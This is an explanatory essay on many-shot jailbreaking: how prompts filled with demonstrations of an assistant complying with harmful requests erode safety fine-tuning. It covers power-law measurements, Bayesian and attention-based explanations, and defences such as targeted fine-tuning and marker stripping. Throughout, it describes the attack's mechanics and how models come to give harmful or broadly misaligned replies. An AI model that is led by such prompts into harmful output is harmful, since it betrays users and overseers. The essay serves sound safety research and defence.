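# Why a few in-context demonstrations can outweigh safety fine-tuning

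## Demonstrations, safety fine-tuning and the puzzle

Safety fine-tuning is a stage of training that makes a large language model less likely to answer harmful requests. It works well on a request that arrives alone, but the model can stop refusing when the same request comes at the end of a prompt full of examples in which an assistant answers other harmful requests. Each example, called a demonstration or shot, consists of one request and the assistant's reply. Because demonstrations are only text in the prompt, they don't change the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), and their effect ends when the prompt is removed.

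A handful of demonstrations is enough only for some models and some behaviours, and others need dozens or hundreds. In Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), models kept refusing after a handful of demonstrations but not after much larger numbers, up to 256. Demonstrations hardly affect some recent models. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026), OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B still refused most harmful requests after as many as 128 demonstrations.

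### How a language model produces a reply

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product with one factor per token, as Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, set out:

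P(reply | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply, and the bar means "given". The prompt appears in every factor, and demonstrations enter the calculation as earlier tokens, like the rest of the prompt.

The model represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes it. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers; the 405-billion-parameter version has 126 layers and activations of 16,384 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

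Each layer has two parts. One processes each token's vector separately, and the other, attention, moves information between tokens. For each position, attention computes a score for that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to sum vectors derived from the same positions. Only attention lets a demonstration early in the prompt affect a later reply, so any explanation of the effect has to be compatible with what attention can carry forward.

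### Pretraining and the three kinds of safety fine-tuning

Developers first pretrain the model on billions or trillions of tokens of text, using gradient descent to adjust its weights in many small steps that each raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. This produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. Prompted with the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it supplies the right name and then continues with fragments about governors, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which adds further training to the base model, answers in two sentences and stops.

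Refusals come from that further training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) describes the usual practice as a mixture of supervised fine-tuning and methods that learn from preferences. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests paired with the replies they want, with refusals for harmful requests, and continue training the model to predict the next token, but only in the replies.

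In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several replies to the same request, and developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to give preferred replies higher scores. They then adjust the language model so that its replies score well. Lambert points out that supervised fine-tuning pushes the model token by token towards a fixed text, while RLHF scores the reply as a whole and can also make replies that people dislike less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

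The resulting model is the aligned model. Researchers usually compare it with its base model by harmful-response rate, the share of test requests that receive a reply judged harmful by a classifier or a person. Qi and colleagues measured this rate on 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. It was 68.6 per cent for the base version of Llama-2-7B and zero for the aligned version. For Google's Gemma-7B, it was 85.4 per cent for the base version and 2.1 per cent for the aligned version.

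### Learning from the prompt

Suppose a prompt pairs "Happy New Year" with "Bonne année", gives a few more English phrases with their French translations, and ends with "Thank you". A capable model supplies "Merci", even though nobody asked for a translation. This is in-context learning, a change in a model's behaviour that comes from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attempts to explain this ability, uses similar translation pairs.

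Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) popularised the term "in-context learning" in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They typically gave the model between 10 and 100 demonstrations of a task, about as many as would fit in its prompt, whereas fine-tuning on a task typically used thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. They used the term both for learning a new task from scratch and for recognising a pattern from pretraining, and left open which of these the model was doing. It is similarly unclear whether a prompt full of examples of compliance teaches a model something new or brings back something that safety fine-tuning had suppressed.

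### The puzzle

Enough demonstrations in a prompt often outweigh safety fine-tuning. This is surprising because fine-tuning uses far more examples than a prompt contains and changes the weights permanently, while a prompt has no permanent effect on the model.

Some of the surprise comes from comparing the number of demonstrations with the number of fine-tuning examples, which leaves out pretraining. Fine-tuning data is large next to a prompt but tiny next to pretraining data. Xiao and Zhu put it at tens or hundreds of thousands of samples, or fewer if they are good ones, against billions or trillions of tokens for pretraining. Pretraining also gave the model its skill at picking up a pattern from context, so twenty demonstrations are given to a system trained almost entirely to continue whatever text it is given.

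Only measurement can show how much safety fine-tuning has changed a given model, so we can't assume that the change is superficial. A well-known version of that assumption, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use with users. Lambert rejects this as a general claim because reinforcement learning after pretraining can raise scores across a range of reasoning tests and takes up a growing share of the computing budget. This is a good objection, but it concerns what fine-tuning can change, not how much safety fine-tuning has changed in a particular model. The relative sizes of the datasets also don't explain why demonstrations outweigh safety fine-tuning in one aligned model but not in another that was also built by a short fine-tuning stage after a vast pretraining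 run.

### What "outweigh" means

Demonstrations "outweigh" safety fine-tuning when they make probable a reply that the fine-tuning had made improbable. The word is a metaphor, since nothing inside the model literally weighs training against the prompt. There are three common ways to write down the change in probability.

In an example with invented figures, a model either complies with a request or refuses it, and it complies with probability 0.01. The odds of compliance are 1 to 99, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, −4.60 (with natural logarithms, as throughout). The negative log-likelihood of compliance is minus the logarithm of the probability itself, 4.61, and a lower value means a more likely reply. Each demonstration adds 0.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65.

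| Demonstrations | Probability of complying | Log-odds | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | −4.60 | 4.61 |
| 5 | 0.11 | −2.10 | 2.21 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 2.90 | 0.05 |

The crossover point is the number of demonstrations at which the demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely than not, meaning its log-odds rise above zero and its probability above one half. In this example, that happens at the tenth demonstration. Each demonstration adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the first five raise the probability by 10 percentage points and the next five by 49. A model can therefore look safe at five demonstrations and compromised at fifteen without any sudden change in between.

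Real replies have many tokens and many possible wordings, so experimenters use more than one measure. The negative log-likelihood of a particular reply is a sum over its tokens, and it can be computed from the model's probabilities even for a text the model would almost never write. The harmful-response rate is the share of the model's actual replies that are harmful. If the probability of a harmful reply rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, a test of 200 requests will most likely produce none both times, while the negative log-likelihood of a harmful reply falls from 13.8 to 6.9. The negative log-likelihood can also fall a lot while refusal remains by far the most likely outcome.

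### Three explanations

In the Bayesian account, demonstrations are evidence about which task or character the text calls for. A hypothesis with a low prior (little weight at the start) gains weight with each example that fits it. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) describes safety fine-tuning in the same terms, as lowering the prior of harmful behaviour while leaving the model just as able to learn that behaviour from examples.

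According to the gradient-descent account, processing demonstrations in a single pass affects the model much as taking training steps on them would. The prompt then works like a brief round of fine-tuning towards compliance, except that the effect disappears when the prompt is removed.

In the early-token account, from Qi and colleagues, safety training changed the model's predictions mainly at the first few tokens of a reply, where refusals begin. Demonstrations would then need to shift only those tokens, because the aligned model behaves much like its base model after them.

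The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts began as general theories of in-context learning, and much of the early evidence that Zhou and colleagues survey comes from small models trained on artificial data. The early-token account began with safety failures in full-size chat models, and most of those failures didn't involve demonstrations.

### What an explanation has to cover

Anthropic found that the effect grows as a power law in the number of demonstrations, and found the same kind of power law for harmless tasks. An explanation based only on some peculiarity of harmful content would not account for this similarity.

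Further safety training helps, but often less than hoped. When Anthropic fine-tuned a model to refuse prompts that looked like many-shot attacks, the model still gave harmful replies, but only after more demonstrations. The type of training also matters. Dai and Patel tested successive versions of one open model, OLMo-3.1-32B. They found that after supervised fine-tuning, even *harmless* demonstrations made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, but they could no longer detect this effect after DPO.

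The behaviour also spreads to topics the demonstrations don't cover. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless financial advice, then asked it about wishes, philosophy and other unrelated matters. A substantial share of those answers were misaligned too. Copying phrases from the prompt could not produce that result without some more general inference.

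The order and framing of demonstrations matter even when their content stays the same. In the models that Dai and Patel found susceptible, harmful demonstrations had a stronger effect when they came just before the final request than when harmless ones separated them from it. Liu and colleagues kept the harmful answers word for word but presented them as documents to consult, and the effect on Gemini almost disappeared. The number of harmful examples in a prompt therefore only partly explains their effect.

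Finally, the spread to unrelated questions varies by model. Liu and colleagues found it in Gemini and xAI's Grok 4.1, but not in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. In Gemini, the effect of the financial examples was strongest at two to eight demonstrations and weakened in longer prompts as refusals rose. This pattern is hard to explain if more demonstrations always produce more of the demonstrated behaviour.

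## How behaviour changes as demonstrations are added

The weakening of the effect in Gemini is unusual. When Anthropic measured the effect over long prompts in 2024, more demonstrations nearly always produced more of the demonstrated behaviour, and one short formula described the growth across several models and tasks. Later results are more complicated, but researchers still describe them in terms of that formula.

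### The 2024 measurements

Anthropic tested its own Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B for three kinds of behaviour. Some tests used harmful requests, such as those for disinformation or illegal goods. Others used yes-or-no personality questions, with demonstrations of an assistant answering as a psychopath or a narcissist might. The rest used innocent questions, with demonstrations of an assistant replying with insults.

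Anthropic summarised its Claude 2.0 results by saying that five demonstrations had no effect and 256 had a consistent effect, but on harmful requests the change between those points was gradual. This table shows the percentage of Claude 2.0's responses that were harmful for four categories of request.

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
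|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The longest of these prompts ran to almost 70,000 tokens. Anthropic saw no plateau, although the rate of harmful responses to discriminatory requests rose by only three percentage points between 128 and 205 demonstrations. The number of demonstrations needed to produce a behaviour more than half the time varied a lot between behaviours. Claude 2.0 passed that level for insulting users after about eight, so "no effect at five" is a rough description. For violent or hateful requests, it was still below one half at 205. On the personality questions, all five models gave the demonstrated answers almost every time with more than 128 demonstrations.

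Anthropic used Claude 2.0 itself to count harmful replies, prompting it with about a dozen labelled examples. Its judgements matched human labels on about 98 per cent of 2,000 test replies. An error rate of 2 per cent hardly matters at 205 demonstrations, but it is larger than any of the rates of harmful replies in the table's first two rows. A separate group at Anthropic later repeated the experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and reached the same conclusions.

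### The power law

Because a rate near zero carries so little information, Anthropic also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of particular harmful replies and averaged it over many requests. As the number of demonstrations n grew, the average followed a power law:

NLL(n) = C n^(−α) + K

K is the value that the NLL approaches as the number of demonstrations grows without limit. C is how far the NLL is above K at one demonstration. The exponent, α, sets how fast the NLL falls towards K.

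If K is zero, taking logarithms gives log NLL = log C − α log n. On a log-log plot, this is a straight line with slope −α and intercept log C. Each doubling of n multiplies the NLL by 2^(−α), or about 0.71 when α is 0.5. If K is above zero, the line flattens out as n grows.

The formula can also be turned round to give the number of demonstrations needed to bring the NLL down to some level L. With K at zero, n = (C/L)^(1/α). When α is 0.5 the power 1/α is 2, so doubling C quadruples the number of demonstrations. For a yes-or-no answer the natural level is the crossover point, where the probability is one half and the NLL is 0.693. With invented values of C and α, the crossover points are:

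| C | α | Demonstrations to reach crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | about 33 |
| 8 | 0.5 | about 133 |
| 4 | 0.25 | about 1,110 |
| 8 | 0.25 | about 17,700 |

Doubling C moves the crossover point from 33 to 133 demonstrations, while halving the exponent α moves it to 1,110. A floor K can matter even more, because no number of demonstrations is enough when K is above 0.693. With C at 4, α at 0.5 and K at 0.5, the crossover takes about 429 demonstrations.

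This is why Anthropic cared which of the three numbers safety training changes. If training only raises C, a long enough prompt still brings out the behaviour. A higher C may be enough to protect a model that accepts only short prompts. To protect a model at every prompt length, training would have to bring the exponent close to zero or raise the floor.

The power law also implies diminishing returns, unlike the invented example in the previous section, where every demonstration added 0.5 to the log-odds. Once a yes-or-no answer is likely, its NLL is close to the odds against it, so under a power law with no floor the log-odds grow roughly as α log n − log C. Going from 100 to 200 demonstrations therefore adds about as much to the log-odds as going from 200 to 400. This slowdown needs explaining if demonstrations are assumed to be equal and independent pieces of evidence.

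The formula breaks down at zero demonstrations because n^(−α) becomes infinite. Anthropic describes the intercept as the likelihood of a harmful reply without demonstrations, but strictly it is the value at one demonstration. The paper's appendix gives a bounded version, C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, which equals C + K at n = 0 and becomes an ordinary power law once n is well above the constant n_c. This version fitted the personality tests better at small n, but Anthropic acknowledged that it was likely to fit at least as well because it has an extra constant to adjust.

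### What moves the intercept and the exponent

Anthropic tracked these curves during its models' ordinary training, using replies that insulted users and replies to deceptive requests. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept, so a harmful reply started out less likely. Neither reduced the exponent, so the curve's slope stayed much the same.

Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer wordings, so the model assigns lower probability to almost any reply written by someone else. This side effect could have accounted for part of the higher intercept. Anthropic checked this by varying the temperature, which spreads out or sharpens the model's probabilities. The best temperature lowered the intercept a little, but much less than reinforcement learning had raised it.

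Anthropic then targeted this failure directly by training a model on prompts with up to ten harmful or harmless demonstrations, always followed by a harmless final reply. After up to a billion tokens of this supervised fine-tuning, it tested the model on prompts with up to 30 demonstrations. The intercept had risen again, but the exponent had hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts, in a smaller model of the Claude 2.0 family, gave the same result.

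After enough of the same supervised fine-tuning, demonstrations of harmless replies no longer made such replies more likely, because the model already gave them readily. But demonstrations of harmful replies still made harmful replies more likely, even though every training example had ended with the model ignoring such demonstrations.

Changing the speaker labels in a prompt also shifted the intercept and again barely changed the slope. In Claude 2.0, unfamiliar labels seemed to make harmful replies more likely. Anthropic suggested that safety training had mostly used the standard format and had less effect on other formats.

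Model size was the only factor that clearly changed the exponent. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given likelihood. This may not hold for every task. On TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics), older Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters fitted a formula in which all models share the same exponent and size affects only the floor, but this formula did not fit the psychopathy questions. On some tasks, then, a larger model is better from the start without making faster use of demonstrations.

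Anthropic also tried changing the prompt instead of the model, on 256 harmful requests. With 205 harmful demonstrations, Claude 2.0's harmful-response rate was 61 per cent. Adding 20 demonstrations of refusal in front of them lowered it to 54 per cent, while a written warning before and after them lowered it to 2 per cent. The refusals may have had little effect because there were so few of them, but the warning was a single instruction, so the number of examples on each side doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

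### Mixed topics and harmless tasks

In most of these experiments, the demonstrations and the final request came from the same category. Anthropic also tested demonstrations from categories other than that of the final request. When the final request came from the deception category, demonstrations from the discrimination category alone had no useful effect, but a mix from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception.

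That result was relatively favourable. When Anthropic repeated the test with each of the four categories as the target, mismatched demonstrations usually had less effect than matched ones, but the effect still grew as more were added. As in Gemini, the behaviour spread beyond the topics demonstrated, and it spread more when the examples were varied. A prompt that shows an assistant answering only one kind of harmful question does not show whether it would answer other kinds.

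Anthropic found the same kind of power law on six harmless question-answering tests, which covered logic, trivia, common sense and similar skills. It ran them on the base model behind Claude 2.0. Anthropic concluded that whatever makes harmful demonstrations work is probably related to in-context learning in general, in which case it would be hard to remove their effect without damaging in-context learning.

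The shared shape is only moderate evidence for a shared mechanism, because many processes produce curves that look like power laws over a range of one to a few hundred demonstrations. Arora and colleagues, for instance, fit similar data with a formula derived from Bayes' theorem. But the shared shape does count against attributing the gradual growth to safety training slowly weakening, since the base model had no safety training.

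### Two toy models of attention

To see how easily a power law could arise, Anthropic worked out two simplified models of how attention might combine demonstrations.

In one of them, the early layers summarise each demonstration in the activation of its last token. An attention head (one of the units that carry out attention within a layer) then gives every summary equal weight and passes on their average. The rest of the model sees the demonstrations only through that average:

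h_n = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Here vᵢ is the vector that the head takes from demonstration i. If the demonstrations are a random sample, h_n varies around a true mean v, and the typical size of its deviation shrinks as 1/√n. The probability of the demonstrated reply is some smooth function f of the average. Deviations in opposite directions cancel on average, which removes the term that shrinks as 1/√n. What remains depends on the square of the deviation, and that shrinks as 1/n:

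average probability ≈ f(v) + c/n

The constant c depends on how much the demonstrations differ and on how sharply f curves. The gap between the probability and its limit shrinks as a power law with an exponent of 1. A longer prompt only makes the average less noisy, so nothing in this model resembles learning.

The other toy model uses the fact that attention weights add up to one. Models usually place some attention on the special token at the start of the text, which leaves less for the demonstrations. If that token gets w times as much attention as a single demonstration, its share with n demonstrations is w/(n + w). For an invented value of w = 10, the share is 91 per cent at one demonstration, 50 per cent at ten and 9 per cent at a hundred. For large n the share falls as w/n, so this model also gives a power law with an exponent of 1.

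In both cases the NLL follows the same law as the probability, provided that the limiting probability isn't zero. But an exponent fixed at 1 can't reproduce Anthropic's own finding that exponents differ between models. The toy models show that attention can produce power laws without a complicated mechanism, but not that real models produce them this way. Anthropic left that test to later work.

### Fine-tuning that flattened the curve

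*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports an exception to the claim that training moves only the intercept. Fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples changed the slope substantially. (Panickssery also co-wrote the Anthropic study.) The training data contained ordinary conversations, a few number-sequence puzzles to preserve in-context learning, and long prompts of harmful or insulting demonstrations that always ended in a proper reply.

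The model was tested on four sets of prompts, two from the same sources as the training data and two new. The table shows the share of replies that Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of two judges, called inappropriate at the longest prompts, which held 48 demonstrations (28 for the third set). The last column gives the slope of the NLL curve after fine-tuning. A negative slope means that demonstrations still made the harmful reply more likely.

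| Test set | Inappropriate before | Inappropriate after | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, source used in training | 44% | 2% | −0.011 |
| Harmful requests, first new source | 29% | 1% | +0.010 |
| Harmful requests, second new source | 21% | 4% | +0.002 |
| Insults, source used in training | 96% | 0% | +0.001 |

Before fine-tuning, the slope for insults was −0.013. Afterwards, demonstrations no longer made the harmful reply more likely in three of the four sets, and in one of those three they made it noticeably less likely. In the fourth set, which came from a source used in the training, demonstrations still made the harmful reply more likely. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that on this set the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at around 256 demonstrations, or about 32,000 tokens, which is four times as much text as their version of the model could take in.

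So the exponent did change, at least over the lengths they measured. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's result to the many different speaker labels in their training prompts, without which the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Prompt length may matter as much. They trained on prompts of 8 to 65 demonstrations and tested on up to 48, so the model had seen prompts as long as the test prompts in training. Anthropic trained on up to ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30. A model could learn to resist prompts of familiar length but not much longer ones, and neither experiment rules this out. Ackerman and Panickssery thought it unlikely because Anthropic's curves kept the same slope into the hundreds of demonstrations, but those curves came from models without this particular training.

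The fine-tuning appears to have weakened harmless in-context learning only slightly. In the main test, the model had to work out from examples alone that it should label a row of ones and zeros as odd or even. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original. But the test is narrow and similar to the number puzzles in the training data. Six varied tasks, like those Anthropic used, would have been more convincing.

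Other abilities held up too. The fine-tuned model refused harmless requests less often than the original, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation over several turns, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference easily explained by chance. The clearest loss was in style. In ordinary conversations from a public chatbot site, the judges preferred the original model's replies about 53 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20 per cent. Neither model's replies were inappropriate, but the fine-tuned model had lost some of the explanatory, list-heavy style that reinforcement learning had given it. Including a larger share of ordinary conversations in the training data might prevent this.

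Ackerman and Panickssery also tried activation steering, adding vectors to the model's activations to sharpen its distinction between the user's text and its own. Weak vectors did not change the effect of the harmful demonstrations. Stronger ones disrupted harmless in-context learning as well, which Anthropic had feared would happen with any defence that acts on the mechanism behind both kinds of learning. Fine-tuning seems to have avoided this problem, perhaps because the model could learn when not to follow a pattern.

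Ackerman and Panickssery also tested a defence in which the company running the model removes the official speaker markers from users' text, so demonstrations can use only imitation markers. In the original Llama model this almost eliminated harmful replies to harmful requests, whereas unfamiliar labels had seemed to have the opposite effect in Claude 2.0. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the small Llama model did not recognise the imitation markers as a conversation. A change of format can evidently move the intercept in either direction, depending on the model.

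### The likelihood of one reply and the rate of harmful replies

All the findings about exponents rest on the NLL of fixed replies, which has two parts:

NLL = −log P(the model complies) − log P(this exact wording, given that it complies)

Only the first part is about refusal. In Anthropic's measurements, the total for replies to harmful requests ran to several hundred. Even if a model had only a one-in-a-million chance of complying, refusal would account for just 13.8 of that, and nearly all the rest would come from the improbability of the reply's exact wording.

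Demonstrations can also reduce the wording part of the NLL. In most of Anthropic's runs, the measured replies came from the same collection as the demonstrations, so a model could pick up their length, tone and layout from the prompt. If the chance of complying falls from 0.4 to 0.2, that adds 0.69 to the NLL. If the wording part drops by 20 at the same time, the NLL falls by about 19.3 overall, and the measured harmful reply becomes much more likely even though the model complies half as often.

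This most weakens Anthropic's conclusion that ordinary safety training does not change the exponent. The evidence for that conclusion came from insults and long answers to deceptive requests, where wording dominates the measurement. If much of the slope reflects a model adapting to a style of writing, there is little reason to expect safety training to change it. The power law on the personality questions doesn't have this weakness, because a yes-or-no answer has almost no wording to learn. Nor do the harmful-response rates, which rose steeply in the same study.

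A rate misses changes in very rare replies, can't go above 100 per cent, and depends on who is judging. It can also fall while prompts get longer, as it did for the financial advice in Gemini. Dai and Patel found the same in Llama 3.1 8B, which answered harmful requests 10.5 percentage points less often with 64 demonstrations (16 harmful and 48 harmless) than with none.

Some researchers have therefore modelled the rate directly. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) proposes a law for models that take images as well as text. The law combines the number of harmful demonstrations, their share of the prompt, the number of harm categories they cover and a measure of adversarial strength. The logistic function, an S-shaped curve, then converts the result from log-odds to a probability. Fitted to one part of the data, the law accurately predicted the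 rates in settings left out of the fit. But the rate moved steadily in one direction in those data, so the test doesn't cover reversals like Gemini's.

Dai and Patel used a related formula, in which the log-odds of complying rise in proportion to log(h + 1), where h is the number of harmful demonstrations. A power law implies the same slowing growth for yes-or-no answers that are likely. They chose this formula to compare harmful and harmless demonstrations and did not test it against other curves, so its agreement with Anthropic's law is suggestive at most.

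### Results on newer models

The models in Anthropic's 2024 study are now several generations old, and public evidence on later Claude models comes mainly from system cards, the reports on testing that the company publishes with each release. In the card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic reported that the model acted on about 25 per cent of requests for harmful advice in a many-shot test taken from the 2024 study, almost the same as Claude Opus 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Safety training between those releases therefore made no measurable difference on this test. A single score isn't enough to tell whether the intercept or the exponent changed, or whether changes in the two cancelled out.

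The 2026 system cards mostly address related questions, and none of the results described here measures how behaviour changes as demonstrations are added. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In conversations of several turns, it performed about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), Anthropic reported that the model resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and to prompts that supply the beginning of its reply. Sonnet 5's results show that a model can become safer overall while becoming more susceptible to particular kinds of prompt.

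The most informative recent measurements are on open-weight models. Dai and Patel varied the number of demonstrations from 4 to 128 and tested each condition on 1,404 harmful requests, each with two different samples of demonstrations. They counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance, so their rates start well above zero:

| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% |
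| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% |

Google's Gemma 4, the newest of the four models, responded strongly to demonstrations. With 64 of them, 48 harmful and 16 harmless, it complied with about 70 per cent of harmful requests. GPT-OSS-20B stayed close to its starting compliance rate throughout. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it specifically against long runs of harmful demonstrations. If so, such training can keep the compliance rate almost flat up to at least 128 demonstrations, well past the ten that Anthropic used in training and the 48 that Ackerman and Panickssery could test.

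## The Bayesian account: demonstrations as evidence about the task

A power law describes how fast demonstrations take effect but leaves open why they have any effect. The Bayesian account looks for the reason in pretraining, where a model learns to predict text of unknown origin. The argument has five steps:

1. Pretraining text comes from many hidden sources, such as tasks, types of document and characters. They are hidden because the text carries no label naming its source.
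2. To predict the next token well, a model has to infer the source from the text so far.
3. Demonstrations are part of that text, so they are evidence about the source. An assistant that has just answered ten harmful requests is probably the kind that answers harmful requests.
4. Safety fine-tuning lowers the prior of the harmful source but does not delete the source.
5. Enough demonstrations therefore make up for the low prior, and the harmful behaviour returns.

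In a recent version of the account, the sources are characters. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), pretraining gives a model a distribution over characters, and later training shifts weight towards those that would have written the replies in the training data. The result is still a distribution, so a prompt can shift it further. *The Persona Selection Model* explains many-shot attacks in this way, as "overwhelming evidence" that the assistant complies with every request.

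### Hidden concepts

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, formalize the first three steps. In their model, every pretraining document has a hidden concept, θ, that stays the same throughout. Short biographies, for example, tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and the concept sets the probability of each move. The document is generated by a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random through unseen states and emits a token at each one. The next state depends only on the current one.

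A model that has learned this distribution perfectly makes its prediction by averaging over the concepts:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | θ, prompt) × P(θ | prompt)

The sum runs over all concepts θ, and the last factor is the posterior, the weight of each concept given the prompt. As demonstrations accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the concept that fits them and the sum approaches that concept's prediction, so the model can learn from examples without being trained to do so.

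One difficulty is that prompts don't look like pretraining text. A prompt that follows "Albert Einstein was German" with "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" jumps from a nationality to a new name, which a biography rarely does. Each join between demonstrations is therefore slightly misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still infers the right concept if, for every rival concept, each demonstration carries more information than the joins take away. They measured this information by KL divergence. For texts drawn from one distribution, this is the average log of how many times more probable that distribution makes the text than another does. When the condition holds, a rival's weight relative to the right concept shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations. If the natural log of that relative weight falls by an average of 0.5 per demonstration, twenty demonstrations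 divide the weight by about 22,000. In the limit of infinitely many demonstrations, the model's top prediction is the best one possible.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The model fits the pretraining distribution exactly.
- The concept behind the prompt is one of the pretraining concepts and has a prior above zero.
- The demonstrations are independent draws from that concept.
- The token that separates demonstrations is not much more likely under one concept than under another.

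The theorem doesn't apply if some rival concepts are too similar to the right one to meet its condition, but Xie and colleagues showed that the error still falls as each demonstration gets longer.

To test the idea, they built GINC, an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents (about 10 million tokens) generated from five concepts. They trained small transformers, the attention-based design that large language models use, and LSTMs, an older design without that kind of attention. They gave both designs prompts of up to 64 demonstrations, each three to ten tokens long. Both became more accurate with more demonstrations and with longer ones. In-context learning failed when the pretraining data came from a single concept, when the data contained every possible transition at random, and when the prompts came from five new concepts absent from pretraining.

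These experiments support the claim that a mixture of sources in the training data can produce in-context learning. They are much weaker evidence about how a large model learns in context, because text generated by five hidden Markov models is far simpler than human writing.

### Adding up the evidence

For safety fine-tuning, the simplest case has two hypotheses. Under H the assistant complies with harmful requests, and under S it refuses them. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior of each one after demonstrations d₁ to dₙ:

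P(H | d₁…dₙ) = P(H) × P(d₁…dₙ | H) / P(d₁…dₙ)

The formula for S has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other removes it:

P(H | d₁…dₙ) / P(S | d₁…dₙ) = [P(H) / P(S)] × [P(d₁…dₙ | H) / P(d₁…dₙ | S)]

If the demonstrations are independent once the hypothesis is given, the last ratio is a product with one factor per demonstration. Each factor is a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable that demonstration is under H than under S. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses the same product for any number of concepts, and makes the same assumption of independence. When every demonstration has the same Bayes factor B, taking logarithms gives a simple rule:

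log-odds after n demonstrations = log-odds before + n × log B

Suppose H has a prior of 0.001 and B is 2. The odds start at 1 to 999, and each demonstration doubles them. After ten demonstrations they are 1,024 to 999, slightly better than even. If training had instead pushed the prior down to one in a million, twenty demonstrations would be enough to pass even odds, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. An attacker can therefore offset this one-time, thousandfold reduction with only ten more demonstrations.

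The number of demonstrations needed to pass even odds depends heavily on the Bayes factor:

| Bayes factor of each demonstration | Prior of 0.001 | Prior of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 73 | 145 |
| 1.41 (the square root of 2) | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 |

With a prior of 0.001, cutting each demonstration's Bayes factor from 2 to 1.1 raises the number of demonstrations needed from 10 to 73. That protects the model far better than making the prior a thousand times smaller. If the account is right, developers should focus more on weakening the evidence each demonstration provides than on lowering the prior.

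### A bound on the number of demonstrations

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, derived a guarantee from a similar model. They write the language model's distribution as a mixture of a harmful part and a safe part:

P = λ P_H + (1 − λ) P_S

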